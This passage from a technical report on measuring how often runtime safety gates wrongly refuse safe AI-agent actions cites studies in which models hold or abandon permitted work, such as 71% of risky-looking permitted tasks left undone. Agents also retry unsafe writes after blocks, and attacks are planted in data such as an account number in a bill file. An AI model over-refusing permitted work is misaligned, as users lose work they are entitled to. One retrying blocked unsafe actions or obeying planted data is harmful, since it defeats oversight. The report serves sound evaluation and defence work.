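At *r* = 2% and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For a task of 100 actions, it is 87%. The gate in the worked example, which has a 20% over-refusal rate, would interrupt 99% of 20-action tasks. To interrupt fewer than 5% of them, a gate would need an over-refusal rate below about 0.26% per action.

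Ray derives the same formula for the opposite error, a judge missing violations, assuming that the gate applies one fixed rule separately at each step and that its decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. Without independence, a 2% over-refusal rate still means an average of 0.4 wrong refusals per 20-action task, but the share of tasks affected can range from 2%, if wrong refusals always hit every action in a task together, to 40%, if no task has more than one.

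Refusals that share a cause tend to occur together. When the payment gate loses its connection to the bank, it may refuse every payment for the rest of the afternoon, though it works normally on other days. Or suppose one task in ten uses a tool that the gate models badly, and the gate wrongly refuses 20% of the actions in those tasks and none elsewhere. The average is again 2% per action, but only about 10% of tasks have any refusals, and most of those have several. The independence formula would overstate how many users are affected and understate how often the gate wrongly refuses their actions.

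The agent's reaction to a refusal also breaks independence. The agent may repeat the refused call, and a deterministic gate with the same evidence will refuse it again. Or it may give up, so the task's later actions never reach the gate. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After a refusal at the first step, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No analysis of recordings made without a gate can distinguish them, so only a closed-loop test, in which the agent sees the refusals and carries on, can measure the gate's effect on tasks.

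The effect of one refusal on task completion varies widely across such tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that control a robot or a simulated body. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. When a guardrail called EMBGuard checked the agent's plans, it raised false alarms at a rate of 26.76%, and completion fell to 45.15%. When EMBGuard also received the agent's camera image, the false alarm rate fell to 18.12%, and completion rose to 50.67%. These completion rates are almost exactly what one would expect if every false alarm made the whole task fail, since 61.87% × (1 − 0.2676) is 45.3% and 61.87% × (1 − 0.1812) is 50.7%.

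Refusals did much less damage in Yu and colleagues' airline tests. They checked their rules against recordings of successful runs by an agent without a gate, and the rules would have refused 31 of its 43 flight-change calls. In live runs with the gate, the agent could ask the customer for confirmation and try again, and task success was 47.6%, compared with 39.2% without the gate. Most of the refusals in the recorded runs were for a missing confirmation, which an agent can easily obtain. A refusal that leaves the agent nothing to do next would do more damage.

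*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures the recovery rate, the share of episodes with at least one rejection that still end in success. It ranged from 21% in the simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail tasks. This rate includes correct rejections and malformed calls as well as wrong rejections, so it does not isolate recovery from over-refusal. The verifier also accepts the agent's last proposal by default after three failed attempts, which a fail-closed gate would not do. In the evaluation of *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of learned guardrails for a coding agent, three reviewers classified 300 runs by hand and found that 55 had lost useful work, with agents abandoning feasible tasks after a guardrail fired.

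### Choices to fix before counting

Several decisions about how to count can change the result more than a real improvement to the gate would, so an evaluator should make them before seeing any data.

Escalation is one of them. Suppose the gate in the worked example passes 100 of its 190 wrongly refused actions to a person instead. The clear rate is still 80%, but the over-refusal rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, because escalated actions are counted in a separate column. If the person approves all 100 and the evaluator counts them as cleared, the reported clear rate rises to 90.5%, even though the gate is no better at recognising safe actions. The clear rate should therefore include only the actions the gate clears itself, and the share of safe actions escalated, *c* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), should be reported next to it.

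Published systems differ on this point. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, counts blocking, rewriting or escalating a harmless workflow as a false positive. *AgentTrust* (2026) has four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A warned action still runs, so it belongs with the cleared ones, while review sends the action to a person or a second policy. In *Parallax* (2026), a learned classifier and other checks blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions when the classifier judged every type of action. The system blocked none of the 50 when it sent the types the classifier often misjudged to a second evaluator. The sample is small, and the zero covers only the final outcome, not the work moved to the second evaluator. That work may matter little if the evaluator is another program, but a great deal if it is a person.

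An evaluator also has to decide whether a refusal still counts after a successful retry. Suppose the agent resubmits each of the 190 refused safe actions once with better evidence, and the gate clears 152 of them. Counted by submission, the gate has now cleared 912 of 1,140 safe proposals, which is still 80%. Counted by intended action, it has cleared 912 of 950, or 96%. If the agent instead submits each refused action three times in total, unchanged, the gate clears 760 of 1,330 safe submissions. The rate per submission falls to 57%, although no more work has been lost. It is worth reporting both the rate on first submissions, which describes the gate, and the rate per intended action, which is closer to what the user experiences. The number of attempts is also worth reporting, because retries take time even when they succeed.

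The clear rate counts all refusals equally, but some matter more than others. Suppose the 950 safe actions are 750 lookups and 200 payments. A gate that refuses 190 lookups and one that refuses 190 payments both have a clear rate of 80%, but the second lets through only 5% of the payments. An evaluator can give each action a weight and divide the weight of the refused safe actions by the weight of all safe actions. If a payment counts ten times as much as a lookup, the weighted over-refusal rate is 6.9% for the gate that refuses lookups and 69% for the one that refuses payments. Zheng and colleagues combine unsafe writes, failed tasks, checking and escalation into one weighted loss, though they treat it as secondary to the separate figures. Choosing weights takes judgement, and someone who chooses them after seeing the results can make either gate look better. Reporting the clear rate for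 each tool avoids this problem.

The hardest choice is what counts as "safe". An action can be safe under the policy as written but not as its writers intended, or the reverse. Yu and colleagues first checked their gate's refusals against a hand-written set of reference rules. These also refused all 228 of the recorded airline calls that the compiled rules refused, and 153 of the 159 retail calls, so refusal precision by that standard was 100% and 96%. They then used a language model, given the full policy, to check the refusals within successful runs, where wrong refusals are more likely. The model classified 21 of 43 airline calls and 36 of 66 retail calls as permitted.

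Of these 57 disputed refusals, 48 came from one ambiguity. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The rules required a new "yes" for every change, while the model counted one "yes" as enough for a whole batch that the agent had announced. Under the model's reading, the airline agent's violation rate without a gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. In six other cases, the recordings showed that the gate was right. In the last three, the gate had blocked a cabin upgrade that kept the same flights on a basic-economy booking, which the airline's policy permits. The compiled rule banned every use of the flight-change tool on such bookings. The reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have exposed it.

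The refused upgrades are over-refusals under the airline's own document but not under the compiled rule. An evaluator can label each action twice, once by the policy the gate enforces and once by what the policy's authors would allow. The evaluator can then base the over-refusal rate on the first label and separately count the refused actions that only the authors would allow. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents' own refusals, accepts a refusal as justified if it rests on a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard. The hazard may be one that no written rule mentions, so the benchmark's over-refusal count can be lower than one based on the policy alone.

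### Other names for these rates

Studies use many names for these quantities, and some similar names have different formulas. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from access control, the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. Selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, uses coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers.

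| Name | In the counts above | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility loss (Ray) | *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) if the gate only clears or refuses | Also counts safe actions that the gate rewrites |
| Transparency (Ray) | *b* = *c* = 0 | Pass or fail; covers only streams of proposals that comply throughout |
| Applicability (Althoubi) | *a* / *N* | *a* counts actions that had the intended effect |
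| Silent rate (Althoubi) | *d* / (*a* + *d*) | *d* counts wrong effects that raised no error |
| False rejection rate (Abaev and colleagues) | *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | Counts whole runs and leaves out some refusals |
| False acceptance rate (Abaev and colleagues) | *d* / (*d* + *e* + *f*) | Counts whole runs |
| Usability rate (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian) | *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | Counts scenarios and includes the agent's own refusals |
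| Benign false-positive rate (*LatentRiskBench*) | (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) | Counts whole workflows, including rewritten ones |
| Coverage (selective classification) | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | Higher if showing an action unsafe also counts as an answer |

Ray's transparency is weaker than completeness in one respect, because it doesn't apply to streams that contain an unsafe proposal. A payment gate that refused all further payments after one proposal over the limit could therefore be sound and transparent, even though it might over-refuse for the rest of the day. Transparency is also stricter than any rate, because a single wrong refusal in a compliant stream violates it.

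Althoubi calculates applicability as a share of all actions, so it would be 76% rather than 80% in the worked example, and it falls when an agent proposes more bad actions. He defines the silent rate as a share of admitted actions, but his headline result of one silent failure in 8,320 trials counts all trials, including edits that the checker refused to apply. Dividing by the admitted edits would give a higher rate.

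Abaev and colleagues report a false rejection rate of 10%, or 8 of 80 harmless runs. Their system also flagged six other harmless runs in which the underlying model had invented a file name or called an irrelevant tool, but they count these separately as model failures. That is reasonable if the flagged calls broke the policy, but users with legitimate jobs still saw 14 of 80 runs stopped, or 17.5%. The 10% is also a rate per run, so it is not comparable with a rate per action. If each run contained ten actions and wrong refusals were independent, an over-refusal rate of about 1% per action would produce a 10% rate per run.

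Coverage depends on what counts as an answer. If only clearing an action counts, coverage in the worked example is 76%. If showing an action to be unsafe also counts, and the gate can do this for all 50 unsafe actions, it has answered 810 of the 1,000 proposals and coverage is 81%. Refusal precision, which is a share of refusals, is different from what Zheng and colleagues call "guard precision", a standard that a guard meets only if it lets through no unsafe write and blocks no safe one.

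## Running the measurement

To apply these formulas, an evaluator chooses a set of proposed actions, labels them, runs the gate on the recorded actions, runs it again with the agent reacting to refusals, and works out how uncertain the results are. The choice of actions comes first because it can change the results by a factor of fifty.

### Choosing the actions

That is roughly the gap between two published figures for Claude Code's auto mode, the learned judge described earlier. Anthropic found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, based on 10,000 real tool calls. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it blocked 22 of 111 safe actions, or 19.8%.

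The two tests used very different actions. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests left the exact targets vague, and the test environment placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones. For example, a user's own job for ticket 4812 sat in the same queue as similarly named jobs that the user had no right to cancel. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the requests by proposing 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues warn that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because they deliberately tested borderline cases.

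The rate also varied a lot within the independent test. Auto mode blocked 6 of 65 safe actions (9.2%) in low-impact settings such as a development queue, but 16 of 46 (34.8%) in high-impact ones such as production. It blocked 13 of 40 safe actions (32.5%) in service-restart tasks and 6 of 57 (10.5%) in job-cancellation tasks. A team whose agent mostly restarts production services would learn little from either headline figure.

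The over-refusal rate also depends on which actions are counted. Auto mode allows read-only tools and file edits inside the project without consulting its classifier. Of the 111 safe actions, 42 were such file edits. Including them gives a rate of 19.8%, which is closer to what a user experiences. Excluding them gives 22 of 69, or 31.9%, which describes the classifier. Anthropic does not specify whether its 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier, or how it decided which ones were harmless.

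The exemption for file edits also let through 51 unsafe actions. In total, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions in this test (81.0%), compared with 17% of the 52 in Anthropic's set. It made both kinds of error far more often in this test than on Anthropic's set, so its high over-refusal rate did not come with better detection of unsafe actions.

A guard's over-refusal rate also depends on what other programs are doing. Zheng and colleagues ran agents against a database that sixteen other programs were also changing. One of their guards refuses a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This guard wrongly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the other programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless, with no change to the guard or the agent.

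To predict the rate in daily use, the evaluator should record proposals made under the same conditions, with the same agent, work, permissions and background activity. Deliberately hard cases are also useful for finding faults, but mixing them into the recorded traffic produces a rate that doesn't accurately describe either set.

### Labelling them

If the domain is small enough, a program can label every possible case. Suppose the payment gate handles whole-euro payments of 1 to 1,000 euros to approved payees, with anything from 0 to 1,000 euros already paid that day. That gives 1,001,000 combinations, of which 500,500 are safe. Suppose also that, as a precaution, the builder has made the gate refuse any single payment above 300 euros. When run on every combination, the gate clears 255,150 of the safe payments and none of the unsafe ones, so its over-refusal rate is 49%.

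The 49% figure is calculated as if a 900-euro payment were as likely as a 90-euro one. If the agent never pays more than 300 euros at once, the precaution blocks none of its safe payments. Enumeration shows exactly which safe actions a gate refuses, but you need recorded traffic to measure how often they come up.

For larger domains, the evaluator can write a second set of rules and compare its verdicts with the gate's. Zheng and colleagues did this with a checker that reads the database's log after each write and compares the overwritten record with a separate table of requirements. Its verdicts matched those of the guard's own conditions in every trial derived from their simulator. The same team developed both for the same sixteen operations, so the agreement could partly reflect shared assumptions. This happened in Yu and colleagues' study, where both sets of airline rules contained the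 same mistake about cabin upgrades.

Applying rules also requires establishing what each action does. Ji and colleagues had exact rules for which jobs, branches and files each request covered, but they used a language model to work out which of these each command affected. A person relabelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. Three of the six disagreements were about whether it is safe to change a permitted target by editing a data file directly instead of using the proper command. More careful labelling would not settle these three, because the policy does not address such edits.

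Human reviewers can handle cases that no rule covers, but they disagree, and the result can depend heavily on whose labels the evaluator uses. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 scenarios that stop just before an agent acts, and the model being tested must allow the action or hold it for review. The benchmark's owners labelled 56 of the actions "proceed" and 50 "hold". Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held 28.1% of the actions labelled "proceed" and allowed 1.0% of those labelled "hold".

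Three other people then labelled the scenarios, and their majority verdict matched the owners' label in 87.7% of cases. By the majority's labels, the models wrongly held 41.1% and wrongly allowed 0.36%. In 17 scenarios, a software fault had also added risk warnings that the scenario writers did not include. Leaving these scenarios out lowers the over-refusal rate by the owners' labels from 28% to 19.4%. The same model answers therefore give a rate of 19%, 28% or 41%, depending on whose labels are used and whether the faulty scenarios are counted. In all three versions the models err mostly on the side of holding, and this finding is more reliable than the exact rate.

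The instructions may explain some of the over-refusal. Serdar and Mertayak told the models to ask a person when an action was materially risky, and listed "external", "sensitive" and "costly" among the signs of risk. Many of the permitted actions fit that description, such as sending a debt notice after signed legal checks, so a model that held the notice may have been following the prompt. The researchers did not test other wordings.

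Reviewers should work without seeing the gate's verdict, and they need the true facts, including any the gate lacked. In the earlier payment example, the 100-euro payment was safe because the bank had never received the previous order. A reviewer who saw only the gate's records could not have known that and might have judged the payment unsafe, which would have made the refusal look correct.

### Matched pairs

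A matched pair is two cases that differ in one fact, which decides whether the action is safe. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it. Before the write goes through, another program changes the record. In one case it updates an audit field, and in the other it changes the validation result to "failed". Both changes raise the version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The version guard refuses both promotions, while a guard that rechecks the safety conditions refuses only the unsafe one.

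Neither guard let through an unsafe write in the 3,520 decisions that tested the declared conditions. The version guard refuses a write whenever the harmless change touches the record and never when it doesn't, so its 80% rate of wrong refusals, reported earlier, depends on the mix of harmless changes in the test. The pairs show why the guard over-refuses, but not how often it will do so in a given company.

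Pairs can also test only the facts that somebody thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the rechecking guard's conditions did not mention, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to use it. The rechecking guard allowed the action in all five cases. The version guard blocked three, because those hazards happened to change the record's version. So some of the version guard's apparently needless refusals protected against conditions nobody had written down. A builder who switches to the more precise rechecking guard has to write those conditions down first.

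In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) vary whether a task looks risky independently of whether it is permitted. They tested agents on 1,000 families of tasks, each containing four versions of one task with the same tools and workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

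The other 71.3% are not all over-refusals, because an agent can also fail a task it is willing to do. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed 4.6% of the same tasks, but it handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, so it mostly lacked the ability. Comparing models within one family is more informative. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%, so most of the standard version's failures were probably due to caution. However, the uncensored version acted safely on only 66.4% of the disguised forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the standard version.

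These figures describe the agents' own decisions. To isolate a gate's effect, the evaluator has to run the same agent with and without the gate. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for GuardAgent, which uses a language model to write code that checks the agent's tool calls.

| Agent | Permitted, looks risky: completed | Forbidden, looks routine: handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28.7% | 99.5% |
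| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with GuardAgent | 36.4% | 98.9% |

The gate barely improved safety with GPT-5.5, which already avoided nearly all the forbidden tasks, and it reduced useful work by ten points. With Gemini, it improved safety by almost eight points and hardly reduced useful work. The measured loss of useful work therefore depends on the agent as well as the gate.

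Anyone testing a fix should run all four versions. Yang and colleagues also trained a module that rewrites an agent's reasoning before it acts. With GPT-5.5, the module doubled completion of the risky-looking permitted tasks to 57.8% and left safety on the disguised forbidden ones at 99.5%. But safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The loss came from the other three versions, where neither headline measure covers safety.

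### Labelling only the refusals

Labelling usually takes the most work. If the gate is sound, only the refusals need labels, and a random sample of them is enough.

Let *C* be the number of cleared actions, *R* the number of refusals and *q* the unknown share of refusals that were safe. For a gate that never escalates, the over-refusal rate is

*r* = *qR* / (*C* + *qR*).

Take a gate that has cleared 760 actions and refused 240. Before anyone labels anything, *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so *r* lies between 0% and 24%. Now an evaluator labels 60 refusals chosen at random and finds that 48 of them were safe. The estimate of *q* is 0.8, which suggests 192 safe refusals, and

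*r* ≈ 192 / (760 + 192) = 20.2%.

For the uncertainty in *q*, a suitable choice is the Wilson interval, which behaves well with small samples. With sample size *n*, observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here the ends of the interval for *q* are 68.2% and 88.2%. Because *r* rises with *q*, the evaluator can put both ends into the formula for *r* to get an interval of 17.7% to 21.8%.

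The shortcut gives a much more precise estimate than labelling a random sample of 60 from all 1,000 proposals. That sample would contain about 57 safe actions, and the interval around 20% would extend about ten points each way. With the shortcut, the soundness proof has already shown that the 760 cleared actions are safe, so even a ten-point error in *q* moves *r* by only about two points.

The method also works when nearly all refusals are correct. If none of the 60 sampled refusals had been of safe actions, *q* would be below about 5% with 95% confidence. That would mean at most 12 refusals of safe actions and an over-refusal rate under 1.6%.

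A simple random sample can miss a tool the agent rarely uses. If only 12 of the 240 refusals are payments, a sample of 60 will contain about three. The evaluator can label all 12 payments and a sample of the rest, then weight each group by its size. Escalated actions need their own sample, since some of them are safe too and belong in the denominator.

### If the gate is not sound

Suppose 40 of the 760 cleared actions were unsafe. The correct over-refusal rate is 192 / (720 + 192), or 21.1%. The rate hardly changes, and because nobody reviewed the cleared actions, you can't tell from the calculation that the gate let through 40 unsafe ones.

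An evaluator of a learned judge has to label the actions it allows as well as those it blocks, because assuming that every allowed action is safe can badly understate the over-refusal rate. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode blocked 49 actions, 22 of which were safe, and allowed 204, 115 of which were unsafe. It therefore blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, an over-refusal rate of 19.8%. Treating all 204 allowed actions as safe would give a rate of 22 / 226, or 9.7%, and would hide the 115 unsafe ones.

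A few cleared actions are worth checking even when the gate has a proof, because the proof assumes that the records and the models of the tools are correct. The check can expose a wrong assumption, but finding no fault is only weak evidence that the assumptions are right. If sixty cleared actions are checked and none has a fault, up to about 5% of all cleared actions could still be unsafe.

### Replaying recorded proposals

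Once the recorded proposals are labelled, the evaluator can run the gate on them without running the agent. This takes little compute, and it makes comparisons fair because every gate receives the same proposals. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three models and replayed each one under every guard.

Proposals from real models can reveal faults that a script misses. One version of the guard compares the record's current version number with the number in the agent's proposal. In scripted trials, where proposals always contained the number the agent had been shown, this guard let through no unsafe writes. With the models' own proposals, it let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record after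 a harmful change. A guard that instead used the number recorded by the host program let through no unsafe writes.

For each proposal, the log has to contain the state the gate would have seen, such as the day's payments and the approved list at that moment. Otherwise the evaluator will be testing old proposals against new records. If the gate refuses an action that the original run carried out, even a perfect log can't show what would have happened next, because the rest of the recording follows from that action.

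### Running the agent with the gate

Better analysis of the recordings cannot remove this limit. In Ray's pair of systems, described earlier, one stops after a refusal and the other tries again. To prevent every violation, the gate has to step in once with the first and twice with the second, but neither the recordings nor the judge's scores reveal this difference.

How much a wrong refusal disrupts a task also depends on how the agent reacts. Anthropic writes that after a false positive in auto mode, Claude usually finds another way and loses only one retry, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

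The table adds 95% intervals to the task results of Ray's 949-episode runs, reported earlier.

| Condition | Calls stopped | Tasks completed | 95% interval | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | none | 25.4% | 22.7% to 28.3% | 45 |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 24.3% | 21.7% to 27.2% | 30 |
| Strict judge | 78% | 18.0% | 15.7% to 20.6% | 4 |

The share of calls stopped was a poor predictor of the effect on task completion. The judge stopped 78% of calls, but completion fell by only 7.4 percentage points, a little under a third of the rate without a gate. The agent was a small model that failed three-quarters of the tasks even without a gate, so many of the stopped calls may have belonged to runs that would have failed anyway. A more capable agent might have seen a larger drop.

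Refusals also changed which attacks worked. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without each judge. With the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Counting only prevented attacks would have made the lenient judge look almost as good as the strict one.

Task completion can mislead if nobody checks how the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes of simulated airline and retail customer service, using two open models and three designs. In one design, the agent acted directly. In the other two, a verifier reviewed each action first, but only one design included the company's policy in the verifier's instructions. An audit script then checked each successful episode for rule violations.

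With GPT-OSS-20B, airline task success was 22.7% without a verifier and 23.3% with the policy-informed one, but every success broke a rule, with or without the verifier. With the smaller GLM-4-9B, the verifier lowered total success from 28.7% to 25.3% but raised success without a violation from 0.7% to 4.7%. Reporting only total success would have made the verifier look harmless with the first model and harmful with the second, and would have left out its effect on compliance in both cases.

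The verifiers also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is part of what Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". More retries would not have helped much. In 28 episodes the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those episodes succeeded. The verifiers, which were language models, sometimes mistook permitted identity checks for actions that change data. Sah and colleagues did not count these wrong rejections, so their results don't give an over-refusal rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the verifier-tax finding as very low certainty because nobody has independently replicated it.

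*BLINDSPOT* offers a better set of categories for scoring whole runs. It classifies each of its more than 2,500 runs, which average 14.7 turns, as a safe completion, a correct refusal, an unsafe completion, an over-refusal or indeterminate. The benchmark measures agents' own refusals, but the categories also suit an agent behind a gate. Over-refusal rates for the 13 models tested ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. Despite refusing so often, Mistral Large 3 also had the highest unsafe completion rate, 58%.

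The "indeterminate" category covers runs that end because a tool or the environment failed, which keeps ordinary breakdowns out of the over-refusal count. But if a fail-closed gate refuses a safe payment because it can't reach the bank, that is an over-refusal even though an outage caused it. An evaluator who files such runs under "indeterminate" will remove from the count the refusals that a sound gate is most likely to make.

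The message that accompanies a refusal also affects how often agents retry, so two tests of the same guard with different messages would record very different numbers of refusals. Zheng and colleagues studied what agents did after a guard correctly blocked a write. When the notice said only that the version had changed and came with a possibly outdated copy of the record, agents retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. With the current record attached, the rate was 26.6%. It was 5.2% when the notice said that a safety condition had failed, and 1.6% when the notice named the condition.

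### Working out the uncertainty

The interval of 18% to 22% calculated above describes the 1,000 recorded proposals. To make a prediction about future traffic of the same kind, the evaluator also has to account for random variation in which actions the agent proposes. If the proposals are independent, this widens the interval to about 17% to 23%.

They usually aren't independent. Suppose the 60 labelled refusals came from 20 tasks, three from each, and refusals in the same task tend to be alike, with a correlation of 0.5. For groups of *m* items with correlation *ρ*, the sample carries as much information as an independent one smaller by a factor of

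1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

That is 2 here, so the 60 labels are worth about 30. The interval for the recorded proposals grows to between 16.5% and 22.2%.

When the correlation is unknown, the evaluator can draw whole tasks at random, with replacement, recompute the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Ji and colleagues did this with their 128 prompts. Auto mode blocked 34.8% of safe actions in high-impact settings, with an interval of 21.2% to 48.9%.

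A large number of decisions can come from a small number of distinct cases. Serdar and Mertayak's 28.1% comes from 1,677 decisions but only 56 scenarios. One scenario, a credit-limit increase with signed fairness checks, accounts for 30 of the 471 wrong holds because every model and setting got it wrong. Testing more models on the same scenarios would not show whether another 56 would give a similar result. Repeating a scripted trial twenty times adds even less information, so Zheng and colleagues report the zero unsafe writes in their scripted trials as a plain count.

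### What to report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on runtime guardrails, which covers the policy and trusted data, the chosen error rates, the agent's view of refusals and the basis of any statistical guarantee. A report on over-refusal needs somewhat more:

- the exact policy, the records the gate trusts, the tools it models and the assumptions behind any soundness proof
- the agent, tasks, permissions and dates that produced the proposals, with hard test cases kept apart from ordinary traffic
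- which actions skip the gate, and whether the rates include them
- who or what labelled the actions, what information they had, how often they agreed and how far the result moves under other reasonable labels
- the numbers of safe and unsafe actions that the gate cleared, refused and escalated, broken down by tool, with sample sizes wherever a number is an estimate
- the over-refusal rate on first submissions and per intended action
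- for a learned judge, the threshold, the data used to set it and the false-clear rate on the same population
- task success with and without the gate, divided into runs that kept to the policy and runs that broke it
- what the agent sees after a refusal, how often it may retry and what happens when the retries run out
- the added tokens, time and human reviews per task
- an interval for each rate, and whether the calculation treats actions, tasks or scenarios as independent

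## Finding out why safe actions are refused

A builder who measures an over-refusal rate of 20% still doesn't know what to fix. A gate may refuse a safe payment because someone worded a rule badly, because it can't reach the bank's records, or because a solver (a program that searches for a proof that the rules hold) ran out of time. A faster computer might help in the last case but not in the other two. The evaluator therefore has to diagnose the wrong refusals one at a time, and can sort them by six causes:

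- The written policy is stricter than its authors intended.
- The rule language cannot express the difference between the safe action and an unsafe one.
- The gate lacks a fact or a permission that the rules require.
- Nobody has modelled what the tool does.
- The analysis is too coarse, meaning that the gate checks a simpler, stricter condition in place of the exact one.
- The solver ran out of time.

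A refusal required by an overly strict policy isn't technically an over-refusal, but it belongs in the diagnosis because the user loses the same work.

### A test for each cause

Each test reruns a refusal with one thing changed. The evaluator needs an exact copy of the decision, including the call, the records at that moment, the rules in force and how the solver run ended. A deterministic gate makes reruns practical. Sankar and colleagues replayed LeanGuard's logs from τ²-bench and reproduced all 7,720 of its decisions. The tests should run on a copy of the gate, because the live gate should not accept facts typed in by an evaluator as evidence.

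1. Apply the installed rules by hand, using the true facts and assuming that people have given any permission the rules require. If the rules allow the action, go to step 3.
2. If the rules forbid it but the policy's authors would allow it, find the most similar action that the authors would forbid. Try to write a rule in the gate's language that allows the first action and forbids the second. If you can, the policy is stricter than intended. If every condition in the language has the same value for both actions, the language cannot express the distinction.
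3. Give the gate a hand-written description of everything the call can do. If it now clears the call, the cause is an unmodelled tool.
4. Restore the original description and add the missing facts or permissions to the records. If the gate clears the call, one of them was the cause.
5. Restore the records and raise the solver's time limit, say a hundredfold. If the gate clears the call, the solver had run out of time.
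6. Otherwise, try to prove the action safe by hand, using only the rules, records and tool descriptions that the gate had. If you succeed, the analysis was too coarse.

If the solver is still running when the longer limit expires, but step 6 produces a proof, the cause is still a lack of time, but the builder should restate the problem rather than wait longer. If no test succeeds, either the refusal has several causes, the gate has a bug, or the action wasn't safe.

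Ciliberto and colleagues' argument implies that a better checker would need new information to remove the refusals found in steps 3 and 4, but not those found in steps 5 and 6.

### Six refused payments

Take the company whose agent may pay approved suppliers up to 1,000 euros a day in total. The agent has paid out 750 euros. The gate refuses every payment in the table, although the company would want to allow them all.

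| Cause | Refused payment | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy stricter than intended | 300 euros for a department that has spent 200. The company meant the limit to apply per department, but the rule adds all departments together. | The policy's owner corrects the rule |
| Rule language too weak | 150 euros. The language can count payments but not add them up, so the builder allows ten payments a day of at most 100 euros each. | Use a language with sums |
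| Missing fact | 100 euros while the outcome of an earlier 200-euro payment is unknown, so the total paid could be 750 or 950. | Ask the bank |
| Tool not modelled | 100 euros by a new express option with a fee that nobody has described. | Describe the option and its highest fee |
| Analysis too coarse | Invoices of 100, 40 and 30 euros in one batch. The gate counts three times the largest, or 300 euros, when the true sum is 170. | Add up the actual amounts |
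| Solver out of time | Forty invoices of 5 euros in one batch. The bank might reject any of them, and the solver tries every combination. | Check only the case where the bank accepts them all |

Forty invoices give 2⁴⁰ combinations of accepted and rejected payments, or about a trillion, so a longer time limit is a poor remedy. Because a rejected payment can only lower the total, the worst case is that the bank accepts all forty. The total is then 950 euros, which the gate can check with one sum.

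Missing permissions need more care than missing facts. Suppose the gate refuses to pay a supplier who isn't on the approved list. The gate's log will be the same whether or not anyone has approved the supplier. If the finance director approved the supplier yesterday and nobody updated the list, the refusal is wrong and someone should correct the record. If nobody approved the supplier, the refusal is correct, however ordinary the invoice looks.

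Yu and colleagues found a harder case when they tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill file. The gate refuses because their policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. An attacker can plant a different account number in the same file, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two numbers, so relaxing it would let the attacker's payment through. Instead, the user could confirm the account number, or the company could keep a trusted record of supplier accounts.

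### What LeanGuard's counts show

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, counting runs with and without an explanation after each refusal. Many of these stops were clearly correct. In 534 cases, for example, the agent needed to use one of its own tools but had usually called one that belongs to the customer's device.

Two groups look more like wrong refusals. LeanGuard stopped 164 calls (9.6%) only because two rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, which fits the first cause in the table. It stopped another 72 because of a software fault involving the precision of prices, so the gate failed closed on a fact it could not process.

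With explanations, task success fell only in retail, from 73.9% to 66.0%. It rose from 68.8% to 71.2% in airline and from 73.3% to 75.8% in telecom. One of the two stricter rules limits how often an agent may modify a retail order, and 158 of the stopped calls failed it. That rule is a likely cause of the drop, but a builder would have to rerun the tasks without it to find out how much it contributed.

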